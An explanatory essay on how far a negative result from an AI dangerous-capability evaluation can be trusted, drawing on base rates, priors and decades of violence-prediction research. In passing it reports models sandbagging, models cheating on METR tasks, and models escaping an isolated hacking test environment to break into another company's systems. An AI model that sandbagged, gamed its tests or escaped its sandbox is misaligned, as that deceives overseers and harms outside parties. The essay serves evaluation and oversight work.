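# How much to trust a negative result from a dangerous-capability evaluation

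## What is a negative result, and why compare it with a prediction of violence?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as launching a cyberattack on a power grid or making a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes run them too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, covers hacking tests that British and American government testers ran on a Chinese model. Before testing, a developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model counts as dangerous and needs safeguards. A negative result is one in which the model did not reach that threshold.

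Psychiatrists and psychologists make a similar kind of finding when they tell courts and hospitals that a person poses a low risk of violence. They have done this for some sixty years, and researchers have checked what the people assessed later did. We can therefore learn from this field how reassuring findings go wrong, though a model differs from a patient in ways that limit the comparison.

A developer might test a new model on forty hacking tasks. Each is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the tester hides a random string, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to find a weakness, break in and read the string out. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds its example argument on such tasks, partly because they are easy to grade, since the model either has the flag or doesn't. The paper proposes setting the threshold by giving the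 same tasks to people. If technically minded amateurs with an internet search solve 8 of the forty and apprentice security professionals solve 20, the developer might set the threshold at 20, reasoning that a model at that level could lift an amateur to the standard of an apprentice attacker. If the new model gets ten attempts at each task and solves 12 tasks, the result is negative. A cautious developer might raise the alarm at 16, which would leave a safety margin of four tasks.

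Real suites look much like this one. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, along with "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps.

### What hangs on the result

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking. A model is rated High if, among other things, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, and must halt development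 until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. A negative result at either level in effect allows the company to proceed without that level's measures.

Two OpenAI models from the summer of 2026 show the difference. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship in July, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not autonomously carry out a full attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI released it with High-level safeguards. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its next model, Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI took this step before it had a positive result, because it lacked a convincing negative one. By September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra*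 (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

Developers used to rely on negative results more than they do now. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes developers as relying primarily on "inability arguments", which are arguments that a model could not do the harm even if nobody tried to stop it. OpenAI now treats its leading models as High or above in both hacking and biology, so its remaining negative results concern higher thresholds and other areas, such as AI self-improvement.

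### Four claims that people rest on one result

When the model in the example solves 12 tasks of forty, people may take the result to support any of these:

1. The model failed these tasks under these conditions.
2. It would fail other tasks of the same kind.
3. It cannot do the harmful thing.
4. Releasing it is safe.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *Declare and Justify* that developers' safety plans implicitly assume that if evaluators cannot get a model to do well on the test tasks, it probably lacks dangerous capabilities and is therefore safe to deploy. This reasoning has two steps, from poor test performance to a lack of dangerous capabilities and from there to safe deployment, and each needs its own support. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to write down their assumptions and defend them.

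A negative result shows only that a model failed under particular test conditions. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, AISI gave each model ten runs, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. A token is a fragment of text, and the budget caps how much the model may read and write in one attempt. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards when testing them on Zero Energy, its hardest range. This prevents a refusal from being mistaken for an inability. With a smaller budget or the safeguards left on, a capable model might have failed.

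We can only infer from a sample that the model would fail similar tasks, and models perform unevenly. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, Digital Watch reports, but did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's hardest capture-the-flag set, according to the security vendor MindFort's summary of OpenAI's preview documentation, but it produced no working exploit of critical severity in the test for the Critical threshold. Because a model can score near the maximum on one hacking test and get a negative result on another, the choice of tasks strongly affects the result. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to pick tasks on which the model does badly.

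Concluding that "it cannot do the harmful thing" requires more assumptions, because testers cannot safely try the harmful thing and must use harmless stand-ins, called proxy tasks. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the inference holds only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. If an attacker or a model can reach the goal without being able to do the proxy task, failure at the proxy proves little. Testers must also have done enough elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, further training or more computing power.

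In biology, a proxy (writing a protocol) has given a much more alarming result than the real task (carrying out the laboratory work). CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial with 153 participants in a working laboratory, which found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the multi-stage work.

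Some test designs depend less on assumptions than others. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body, describes three common designs. A developer can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it already judged safe enough, but any mistake in that judgement then carries over to the new negative result. It can test for a "bottleneck", a skill that experts believe stands between would-be attackers and serious harm. A negative result is then only as reliable as the experts' belief. Or it can simulate a large part of an attack from end to end, with and without the model, and measure the difference. This design doesn't require anyone to identify the right bottleneck, but it takes more people and time.

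A negative conclusion sometimes rests on very little test data. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, discarded the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, which left no data for several of the long tasks. It estimated that the model could handle tasks that take humans 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but did not regard this as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, citing other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert forecast rather than a measured inability.

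To show that release is safe, the template by Goemans and colleagues also requires that the developer has considered the easiest ways to cause harm, watches for new kinds of attack after release, and can take the model offline if one appears. Nobody can take a model offline once its weights are public. Other dangers, such as biological ones, need separate arguments, and how much risk is acceptable depends partly on the model's benefits, which hacking test suites don't measure. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds that the model must remain unable to do the proxy tasks as it learns or as people modify it during deployment.

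Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. For example, someone who is 90% confident in each of the three steps, assuming the earlier steps hold, should be about 73% confident in the whole chain (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If a step fails, release could still be safe for some other reason, but the test result would not show that.

### The terms, in counts

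In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a tester runs the hacking suite on 1,000 models, and we already know which of them have the dangerous capability.

| | Truly dangerous | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Test clears the model (negative result) | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all models that are dangerous, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of safe models that the test clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%. The 20 dangerous models that the test cleared are false negatives.

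Anyone who holds a negative result wants to know what share of cleared models are truly safe. This share is the negative predictive value, and here it is 810 of 830, or 97.6%. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity. The test misses 20% of dangerous models, yet only 2.4% of the models it clears are dangerous. Both figures are correct, but a developer who wanted to reassure the public would quote the 2.4%, which makes the test look better than it is because 90% of these models were safe before anyone tested them.

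The likelihood ratio separates the test's contribution from the fact that most of the models were safe to begin with. It is the share of dangerous models that test negative (20 of 100) divided by the share of safe models that do (810 of 900), which gives 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test, 100 to 900, by this ratio gives the odds after it, 20 to 810. A ratio near 1 would mean that the tester had learned almost nothing from the result.

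### Violence risk assessment

The same table works for people, with "later violent" in place of "truly dangerous". In a violence risk assessment, a mental health professional judges how likely a person is to harm others, in what way and under what circumstances. *Risky Business* (2011) describes the main settings: proceedings to commit someone to hospital against their will, sentencing hearings, decisions about release from a forensic hospital (one that treats offenders), and hearings in many US states on whether to confine a sex offender after the prison sentence has ended. A person wrongly judged high risk can lose their liberty, and a false negative, where someone judged low risk is later violent, can leave another person injured or dead.

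Assessors judge the risk of violence in one of three ways. The oldest is unaided clinical judgement, in which the clinician decides what to look at and how much it matters. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* credits this method with flexibility and speed, and likens the first alternative, actuarial scoring, to the way insurers work. An actuarial tool such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide has fixed items and fixed rules for adding them up. The assessor compares the total with the rates of violence among the people studied to build the tool. Structured professional judgement lies between the two. The assessor rates a set list of factors that research supports, but reaches a verdict without a formula. *Susceptibility (risk and protective) factors for in-patient violence and self-harm* names the HCR-20 as the leading instrument of this type.

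The best method has been in dispute since the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that formulas predict better than clinicians. Critics reply that a formula ignores whatever is unique to the case. *The development and validation of the Youth Actuarial Care Needs Assessment Tool* cites several meta-analyses in which actuarial and structured instruments predicted about equally well. In AI testing, a fixed pass mark on forty hacking tasks resembles actuarial scoring, whereas OpenAI's verdict on Astra, which combined benchmarks with expert-led assessments, looks more like structured professional judgement. The psychiatric evidence gives no strong reason to distrust this kind of expert discretion, as long as the experts work from a set list.

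### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Dangerous-capability evaluation and violence prediction both use imperfect tests to look for rare harms. OpenAI uses the term "severe harm" only for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It notes that some of the harms it guards against have never happened.

In both cases, the subject may have something to hide. A patient who wants to go home has a motive to hide violent thoughts, and a model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, a 2026 critique of the company's argument that its model was incapable of scheming, argues that the possibility of sandbagging alone makes test scores lower bounds on ability.

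The person or model being assessed can also change. In the terms that Palo Alto University teaches, psychologists separate static factors, such as a history of violence, from dynamic ones, such as anger or substance use. A model's tools and instructions can similarly change after the test, and capabilities change even faster from one model to its successors. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. On Zero Energy, AISI saw GPT-5.6 Sol fail every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeed in every completed run. The later results came from new models, so they don't show that the earlier negative results were wrong, but those earlier results no longer reflected what the company could offer.

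The comparison fails first because the two assessors are trying to find out different things. Almost any adult can hurt someone, so the clinician forecasts whether a particular person will. A capability test measures what a model can do, whatever the model or its user intends. A correct finding that a model can't do something is worth more than a correct forecast of good behaviour, because it holds even if the user is malicious. It is also easier to overturn, since a single success refutes it.

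Testers also routinely give a model the same test many times, with no memory of earlier attempts and under different conditions. This gives them evidence that psychiatry could never collect, because a clinician cannot put a patient in the same provoking situation ten times, wiping the patient's memory and changing the drugs between attempts. The stakes are also higher with a model, because a false negative on a released model applies to every copy in use, whereas a mistaken "low risk" judgment about a patient concerns one person.

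The most serious difference is that researchers can trace people after release and count who was violent, whereas AI testers seldom have an outcome to count. Those counts let researchers check a tool's calibration (whether about one in ten of the people given a 10% risk are later violent) and validate it externally, by testing it on people other than those used to build it. With AI, if a developer holds a model back, nobody learns what it would have done. If the developer releases it with safeguards and no catastrophe follows, the model may have been incapable, the safeguards may have worked, or no capable attacker may have tried. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that evaluators had no track record in forecasting the capabilities of future models, and that there might be too few generations of models to establish a track record before models became dangerous.

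The outcome is occasionally visible. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. One such event can disprove a claim that a model is unable to attack real systems, though years without one would not prove the claim.

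## How does the base rate change what a negative result is worth?

In the table of 1,000 invented models, only 2.4% of the models that the test cleared were dangerous. That figure is based on assuming that 10% of all the models were dangerous. If a larger share were dangerous, a larger share of the models cleared by the same test would be dangerous too.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of this effect. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a model is dangerous divided by the chance that it is safe:

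odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Dangerous models then get a negative result 30% of the time and safe models 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a negative result is 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. A negative result from this test always cuts the odds of danger to a third of their previous value. The probability of danger after the test therefore depends on the probability before it, known as the prior.

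With a prior of 2%, 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous. The test clears 6 of them and 882 safe models, so a cleared model has about a 0.7% chance of being dangerous. With a prior of 40%, 400 are dangerous. The test clears 120 of them and 540 safe models, so the chance is about 18%. A developer who would release a model at 0.7% might well hold it back at 18%, even though the test result is the same.

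### A test that clears everyone

If 2% of models are dangerous, a sham test that clears every model without examining it has a negative predictive value of 98%. The real test, with its 70% sensitivity, has a negative predictive value of 99.3% in the same group. The two figures are close even though the sham has a sensitivity of zero and a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which means its result provides no evidence about whether a model is dangerous. The difference is clearer when dangerous models are more common. At a base rate of 40%, the sham's negative predictive value drops to 60% and the real test's to 82%.

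A negative predictive value means little until we compare it with the value we would get by clearing every model, which is 100% minus the base rate.

Singh, Grann and colleagues (2012), in *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia*, followed 13,806 people in Sweden who had left hospital between 1973 and 2004 with at least two diagnoses of schizophrenia. They wanted a quick way to identify patients who were very unlikely to commit a violent crime, so that clinicians could save full assessments for the rest. Their checklist gives one point each for being male, being young (with a cutoff at 32), having any previous criminal conviction, abusing alcohol and abusing drugs. It clears anyone who scores 0 or 1. They built it on half of the patients and tested it on the other half.

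Of the 2,359 people in the first half whom the checklist cleared, 2,353 (99.7%) had no conviction for violence within a year. But in the whole group, only 47 of the 6,645 people whom the researchers could follow for the year had such a conviction, so clearing everyone would have been right 99.3% of the time.

The study also reports the checklist's AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on the base rate. The curve plots the share of offenders a tool flags against the share of non-offenders it flags, at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen offender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-offender. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The checklist's AUC was 0.67, which is modest.

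Singh and colleagues instead argue that the predictive values showed what the checklist was good for, and that a reader who saw only the AUC might have dismissed it as useless. They are right that it was useful, but the 99.7% is weak evidence of that, because a clerk who cleared the same number of patients at random would have been right about 99.3% of the time. The checklist cleared 6 of the 47 people who were later convicted, whereas the clerk would have cleared about 17. This is the better argument for the checklist because it would still hold in a more violent group.

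The checklist cleared 13% of the later offenders (6 of 47) and 36% of everyone else (2,353 of 6,598), so the likelihood ratio for a negative result is about 0.36, close to the one third in the invented example. Although 99.7% of the people it cleared did not go on to offend, its negative result was about as informative as one from a test that leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of danger when the prior is 40%.

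The researchers recalculated the predictive values for other base rates. As the rate of violent conviction rose from 2% to 10%, the one-year negative predictive value fell from 0.99 to 0.96, meaning that the share of cleared people who would offend rose from about 1% to about 4%. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who offend, rose from 0.03 to 0.13. A longer follow-up has the same effect. Over five years, 224 of 5,666 people had a violent conviction, including 22 of the 1,983 whom the checklist had cleared. Those 22 are 1.1% of the cleared group, more than four times the one-year figure. A base rate therefore needs a stated period, because people who are low risk over one year may not be low risk over five.

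According to a press release reposted by TherapyToronto (2012), a broader review led by Seena Fazel also found that such tools seem to identify low-risk people accurately but should not be the sole basis for decisions about detention or release.

### Which group's base rate applies?

Base rates differ between places as well as periods. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* compared results across studies and found that people with the same "high risk" label were violent more often where violence was more common in the population. It concluded that nobody should attach a fixed probability to a label without knowing the local base rate.

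Even within one population, a person belongs to many groups. In the Swedish data, 0.7% of all patients had a violent conviction within a year, compared with 1 in 605 (0.2%) of those who scored 0 and 3 in 221 (1.4%) of those who scored the full five points. A forty-year-old woman with no criminal record and no history of substance abuse belongs both to the group of all patients and to the group who scored 0. Philosophers and statisticians call the choice between such groups the reference-class problem.

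In 2007 the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke raised a more radical objection, that we can learn almost nothing about any one person from group rates. Imrey and Dawid set out this argument and reply to it in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2014). If Hart and his co-authors were right, a "low risk" finding about a person would be nearly worthless, however good the tool.

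Take the lowest score on the Static-99, an actuarial tool. Of 107 offenders with that score, 14 reoffended, or 13%. Because 107 people are only a sample, the true rate for everyone with this score could be somewhat higher or lower. Wilson's formula, a standard method from 1927, gives a range for it:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. With p = 13% and n = 107, the range runs from 8% to 21%. Hart and his co-authors kept p the same and set n to 1 to get a margin of error for one offender, which gave a range from 0% to 84%. They found similar ranges throughout the two tools they examined, and judged the individual margins "so high as to render the test results virtually meaningless".

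Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, objected that the formula is meaningless with a sample size of 1 when the 13% came from a sample of 107. They also asked what "individual risk" could mean if all we know about someone is which group they are in. Hart and his co-authors accepted some of the statistical criticisms but maintained that their conclusion was still correct.

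Imrey and Dawid's reply is more thorough. Setting n to 1 describes a sample of one offender of whom 13% reoffended, which nobody could observe. The formula is also unreliable for tiny samples. With one person and a true risk of 20%, the supposed 95% range would contain the true value only 80% of the time. Their main point is about what the data can show. They distinguish a person's *individualized* risk, the rate in a group that shares the person's known characteristics, from the person's *individual* risk, a probability peculiar to that person.

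In one imaginary population, everybody has a 60% chance of reoffending, while in another, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If researchers sample two people and observe each once, the chances of finding two, one or no reoffenders are 36%, 48% and 16% in both populations. However many people they sample, researchers can't tell the populations apart unless they observe the same people repeatedly. A follow-up study that records one outcome per person therefore can't support any margin of error for individual risk.

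This seems right, and it means the group rate can still guide decisions. If courts detain people from groups that reoffend often and release people from groups that seldom do, there will be less violence and less needless detention, even though nobody can say which releases were safe. But the reply leaves the choice of group open. Imrey and Dawid accept that two instruments can put the same person in different categories, and that a tool may need new checks before use in a different community. They also doubt that many people would want an assessor to ignore a specific fact, such as a physical incapacity, just because the tool has no item for it.

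AI testers can repeat a task with the same model, so they can collect the kind of data that Imrey and Dawid say individual risk requires. If a model solves a task in six of ten attempts, the tester has learned something about that particular model. But this success rate is for the test task, and the tester still needs a prior to estimate the chance that the model is dangerous. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also shows that a clean record can mean little when the failure is rare.

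### Setting a prior for a model

Evaluators have to estimate the prior probability that a model is dangerous from trends, earlier models and related tests, because no register records what thousands of past models turned out to be capable of. Even if one existed, the share of past models that were dangerous would be a poor prior for a company's new flagship, because the company built it to outdo them.

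METR relied on the trend in models' time horizons when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The new model's horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, against 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was in line with the trend. METR then simulated many growth rates that fitted OpenAI's past models, allowing for the company having had similar models internally before release. Its worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, a figure that only 2.5% of the simulations exceeded. METR judged that models at that level would still be very unlikely to automate AI research or to survive on their own outside human control.

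The result is in effect a low prior for the next six months of models. METR acknowledged that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months and could not rule out a break in the trend from a new algorithm or a large increase in computing power.

A prior about hacking ability can go out of date within months, or even between two versions of one model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9, so a tester's prior would have depended heavily on which estimate they used. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. AISI also found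 that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, when no model had solved it before.

Priors based on earlier models tend to fail when a new kind of model arrives. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests a method for predicting a model's ability. The method compares records of the model's work with those of earlier models, pair by pair, on tests that have become too easy to separate them by score. The predictions were generally accurate, even for models stronger than any in the comparison set. But when reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) arrived in early 2025, the method underestimated their mathematical ability. Underestimating a dangerous capability in this way would make a negative result look more trustworthy than it was.

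A model's scores on related tests can help set the prior for that model. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index of general capability, and fits a curve that gives the expected score on each benchmark at each level of the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that a single benchmark can miss even a large difference between models if it is too easy or too hard for them. A tester could use such a curve to estimate what a model of a given general ability should score on a hacking test. If the model scored far lower, the tester would have a reason to look for faults in the set-up before accepting the negative result. However, the rate of progress on the index can itself change. Epoch AI found that the index's frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a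 year for non-reasoning models.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a version that predicts harm directly. Trials that measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous can take months, so the paper suggests using past trials on older models to fit an equation that predicts the measured help from benchmark scores. Developers could then estimate the danger of a minor new version from its scores, and run new trials only as spot checks or when the estimate crossed a set level. The paper warns that the benchmarks that predict biological risk may differ from those that predict hacking. An equation fitted to older models would also presumably be as unreliable as other priors when there is a break in the trend.

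Basing the prior on related tests also risks counting the same evidence twice. Bayes' rule lets us multiply the prior odds by the test's likelihood ratio only if that ratio accounts for the evidence already in the prior. If the tester ran the benchmarks and the hacking test with the same poor prompts and small token budget, these faults may have lowered every score. A low score on the hacking test then adds little to the low benchmark scores, and its likelihood ratio is closer to 1 than the test's record suggests.

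Sometimes a conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. METR's finding on GPT-5.6 Sol relied on the long-term trend and on other scores. METR measured the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, a range so wide that it could hardly change anyone's opinion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a similar case at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. Staff who use a model every day may judge it well, but their answers would do little to persuade a sceptic who began with a different prior.

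### The same negative result, one generation later

A negative result becomes less reassuring as the prior rises, as the example of the developer with forty hacking tasks and a threshold of 20 shows. Suppose the developer uses a trend to forecast how many tasks each new model could solve at its best, and the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four tasks, so about two forecasts in three are within four tasks of the truth. The prior is the chance, given the forecast, that the model can really solve at least 20 tasks. The developer runs the same test on each model and always gets a negative result, which has a likelihood ratio of one third.

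| Model | Forecast ability (tasks) | Chance of danger before the test | Chance after a negative result | Likelihood ratio needed to get down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 2.3% | 0.8% | about 1/2 |
| Second | 16 | 16% | 6% | about 1/19 |
| Third | 19 | 40% | 18% | about 1/66 |
| Fourth | 22 | 69% | 43% | about 1/220 |

After the fourth negative result, the odds that the model is safe are not much better than even. For a negative result to lower the third model's chance of being dangerous to 1%, a test with 90% specificity would need a sensitivity of almost 99%. These figures are invented, and a fixed ratio of one third is a simplification, since a model that solved only 5 tasks would be more reassuring than one that solved 19. But the required strength of evidence rises quickly under any similar assumptions, and a developer that reuses its old test gets no stronger evidence.

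Anthropic's recent findings show that the prior is rising and that it is difficult to keep tests ahead of it. According to *Overview*, a third-party summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating research, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Progress on Epoch's index had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where one placed the break in the trend, though Anthropic credited human researchers with the advance.

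Anthropic also found that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 could not substitute for the rare expertise needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that, to MCNAIR's knowledge, the newest automated test for this threshold appeared with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic also ran human-led evaluations, so its finding did not depend on that test. Still, if both models had failed the test by the same amount, the result would have been less reassuring for Mythos 5.1 to the extent that it was the more capable model.

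OpenAI's Astra has met the Critical threshold for hacking, so the prior for a more capable successor is too high for an ordinary negative result to be reassuring. If OpenAI gave the successor a 90% chance of meeting the threshold, and it then tested negative on an evaluation with a likelihood ratio of one third, the chance that it met the threshold would still be 75%.

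## How many violent people have risk assessments missed?

Giving a test a likelihood ratio of one third requires knowing how often it clears dangerous cases. With patients, the only way to find out is to follow those an assessor cleared and count how many are later violent. Researchers have done this since the late 1960s, and their counts have depended a good deal on how thoroughly they searched for violence.

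### Baxstrom and the early follow-ups

In 1959 Johnnie Baxstrom went to prison in New York for assault. A prison doctor certified him insane, and the state moved him to Dannemora, a hospital for mentally ill prisoners, and kept him there after his sentence ended in 1961. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966) the US Supreme Court held that New York had denied him equal protection by holding him without the jury review available to other people facing civil commitment or a court's finding that he was dangerously mentally ill. The state then moved nearly 1,000 patients from its two hospitals for the criminally insane to ordinary mental hospitals, and some later went home.

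The state had been holding these people as dangerous, so their release was an accidental test of that judgement. Researchers at the state's mental health department traced a sample, 98 of whom had returned to the community. Police arrested 20 of the 98, but half of the resulting convictions were for public drunkenness, disorderly conduct or vagrancy. The researchers therefore counted violence against other people that led to an arrest or a return to hospital, and found that 14 of the 98 had been violent.

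About six in seven of the patients had done nothing violent that anyone recorded, and the case became standard evidence that psychiatrists over-predict violence. But the patients were an unusual group. They were middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in hospitals for the criminally insane, and many may have been less dangerous when they came out than when they went in.

In the same data, police had arrested only seven of the 14 violent patients for their violence. The other seven had gone back to hospital, some of them for behaviour very similar to what police had arrested others for. Counting only arrests for violence would have missed half of the violent patients.

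The researchers also looked for a rule that would have picked out the 14 violent patients. They flagged anyone who was under 50 and scored at least 5 on a 15-point scale of criminal history. This rule flagged 36 patients, 11 of whom were violent, and cleared 62, of whom 3 were violent. That gives a negative result a likelihood ratio of about 0.3, but the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing who had been violent, which makes any rule look better than it is. They also pointed out that the rule made 28 mistakes (25 false alarms and 3 misses), while predicting that nobody would be violent would have made only 14. Counting mistakes this way favours clearing everyone whenever violence is rare, because a missed assault counts the same as a false alarm.

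In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan reviewed the research and concluded that no more than one in three of psychiatrists' and psychologists' predictions of violence were correct. The predictions covered several years and concerned institutionalised people who were mentally ill and had been violent before. Mossman's *Assessing the Risk of Violence* (2000) reports that a US Supreme Court dissent soon cited Monahan to argue that such testimony was wrong two times out of three, and that by 1993 the court was calling the predictions inaccurate.

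Mossman objects that Monahan's figure covers only the people whom clinicians called dangerous. An airport metal detector might catch 99.9% of armed passengers and still give 99 false alarms for every real one, because so few passengers carry weapons. In one study Monahan reviewed, by Harry Kozol and colleagues, clinicians judged 49 people dangerous, and 35% of them were violent within five years. The clinicians judged another 386 people safe and were right about 92% of them. Mossman concludes that these clinicians were reasonably accurate.

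About 17 of the 49 people the clinicians flagged were violent, as were about 31 of the 386 they cleared, so they missed roughly 31 of the 48 violent people, or nearly two in three. Their clearances were right 92% of the time, a small improvement on the 89% they would have achieved by clearing all 435 people, and the likelihood ratio for being cleared was only about 0.7. The study found both over-prediction and under-prediction, but for many years the debate was almost entirely about over-prediction.

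### Asking patients and their families

The early studies relied mostly on official records, but Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner also used interviews in *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others* (1993). They recruited patients at the emergency department of a psychiatric hospital in an American city, and followed 357 whom clinicians there had judged likely to be violent. They matched each with a comparison patient of the same age, race, sex and admission status. For six months they interviewed the patients and someone who knew each patient's life well, and read the official records. They counted any incident in which a patient laid hands on another person or threatened someone with a weapon.

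Of the patients clinicians had predicted would be violent, 53% were, compared with 36% of the comparison group. The predictions were better than chance overall, but not for women. By design, half the sample were flagged patients. In this sample, not being flagged had a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, about the same as in Kozol's data.

More than a third of the patients who had raised no special concern were violent within six months, far more than the 8% in Kozol's cleared group over five years. Lidz and colleagues report that their method found more violence than other methods had, but some of the gap has other causes. Their definition of violence was broad. They also chose comparison patients who resembled the flagged ones, so the rate among all the unflagged patients in the department may have been lower than 36%.

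*Dangerousness Commitments* (Zeiss, Tanke and colleagues, 1996), a smaller, later study that used only records, compared two groups of 31 patients at a Californian veterans' hospital. Staff had tried to detain the first group for a further 180 days as dangerous. They had held the second group for 14 days as dangerous and then had not tried to hold them any longer on those grounds. Over the next one to five years, hospital files and state criminal histories showed assaults by 19 of the first group (61%) and 8 of the second (26%). The second group's rate falls between Kozol's 8% and the 36% in Lidz and colleagues' comparison group. The two groups hardly differed in the first year, perhaps because the longer stay in hospital kept the first group from assaulting anyone.

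Zeiss and colleagues describe the decision not to seek longer detention as right in 74% of cases. They acknowledge that hospitals under-report assaults, but think it likely that the records included all the serious ones and that the missing incidents were spread randomly across both groups. Even if they are right, some patients they counted as correctly cleared had probably assaulted someone, so 74% is better read as an upper limit.

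The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study used three sources on a larger scale. According to the University of Virginia School of Law's *MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Data*, the researchers enrolled 1,136 patients aged 18 to 40 from acute psychiatric wards in Pittsburgh, Kansas City and Worcester, Massachusetts, between 1992 and 1995. Every ten weeks for a year after discharge, they interviewed each patient and an informant, usually a relative or friend who saw the patient at least weekly. They also collected arrest and hospital records. Two coders then merged the reports of each incident to avoid counting it twice. Violence meant an assault that caused injury, a sexual assault, an assault with a weapon, or a threat with a weapon in hand.

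Torrey, Stanley and colleagues present a debate about the study's results between two critics and the researchers who ran it. Of the 951 patients the researchers followed, 262 (27.5%) committed at least one violent act over an average of 41 weeks, for a total of 608 violent acts. Staff had decided that these patients could go home, although discharge from an acute ward is not a formal finding of low risk.

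The debate also gives some idea of how much the choice of sources matters. The critics compared the 27.5% with a North Carolina survey based on interviews with discharged patients and people close to them. In that survey, 14% of the patients committed serious violence over 18 months. The MacArthur researchers replied that their rate might be higher because the North Carolina survey had not used criminal and hospital records. That can be only part of the explanation, because the two studies also defined violence differently.

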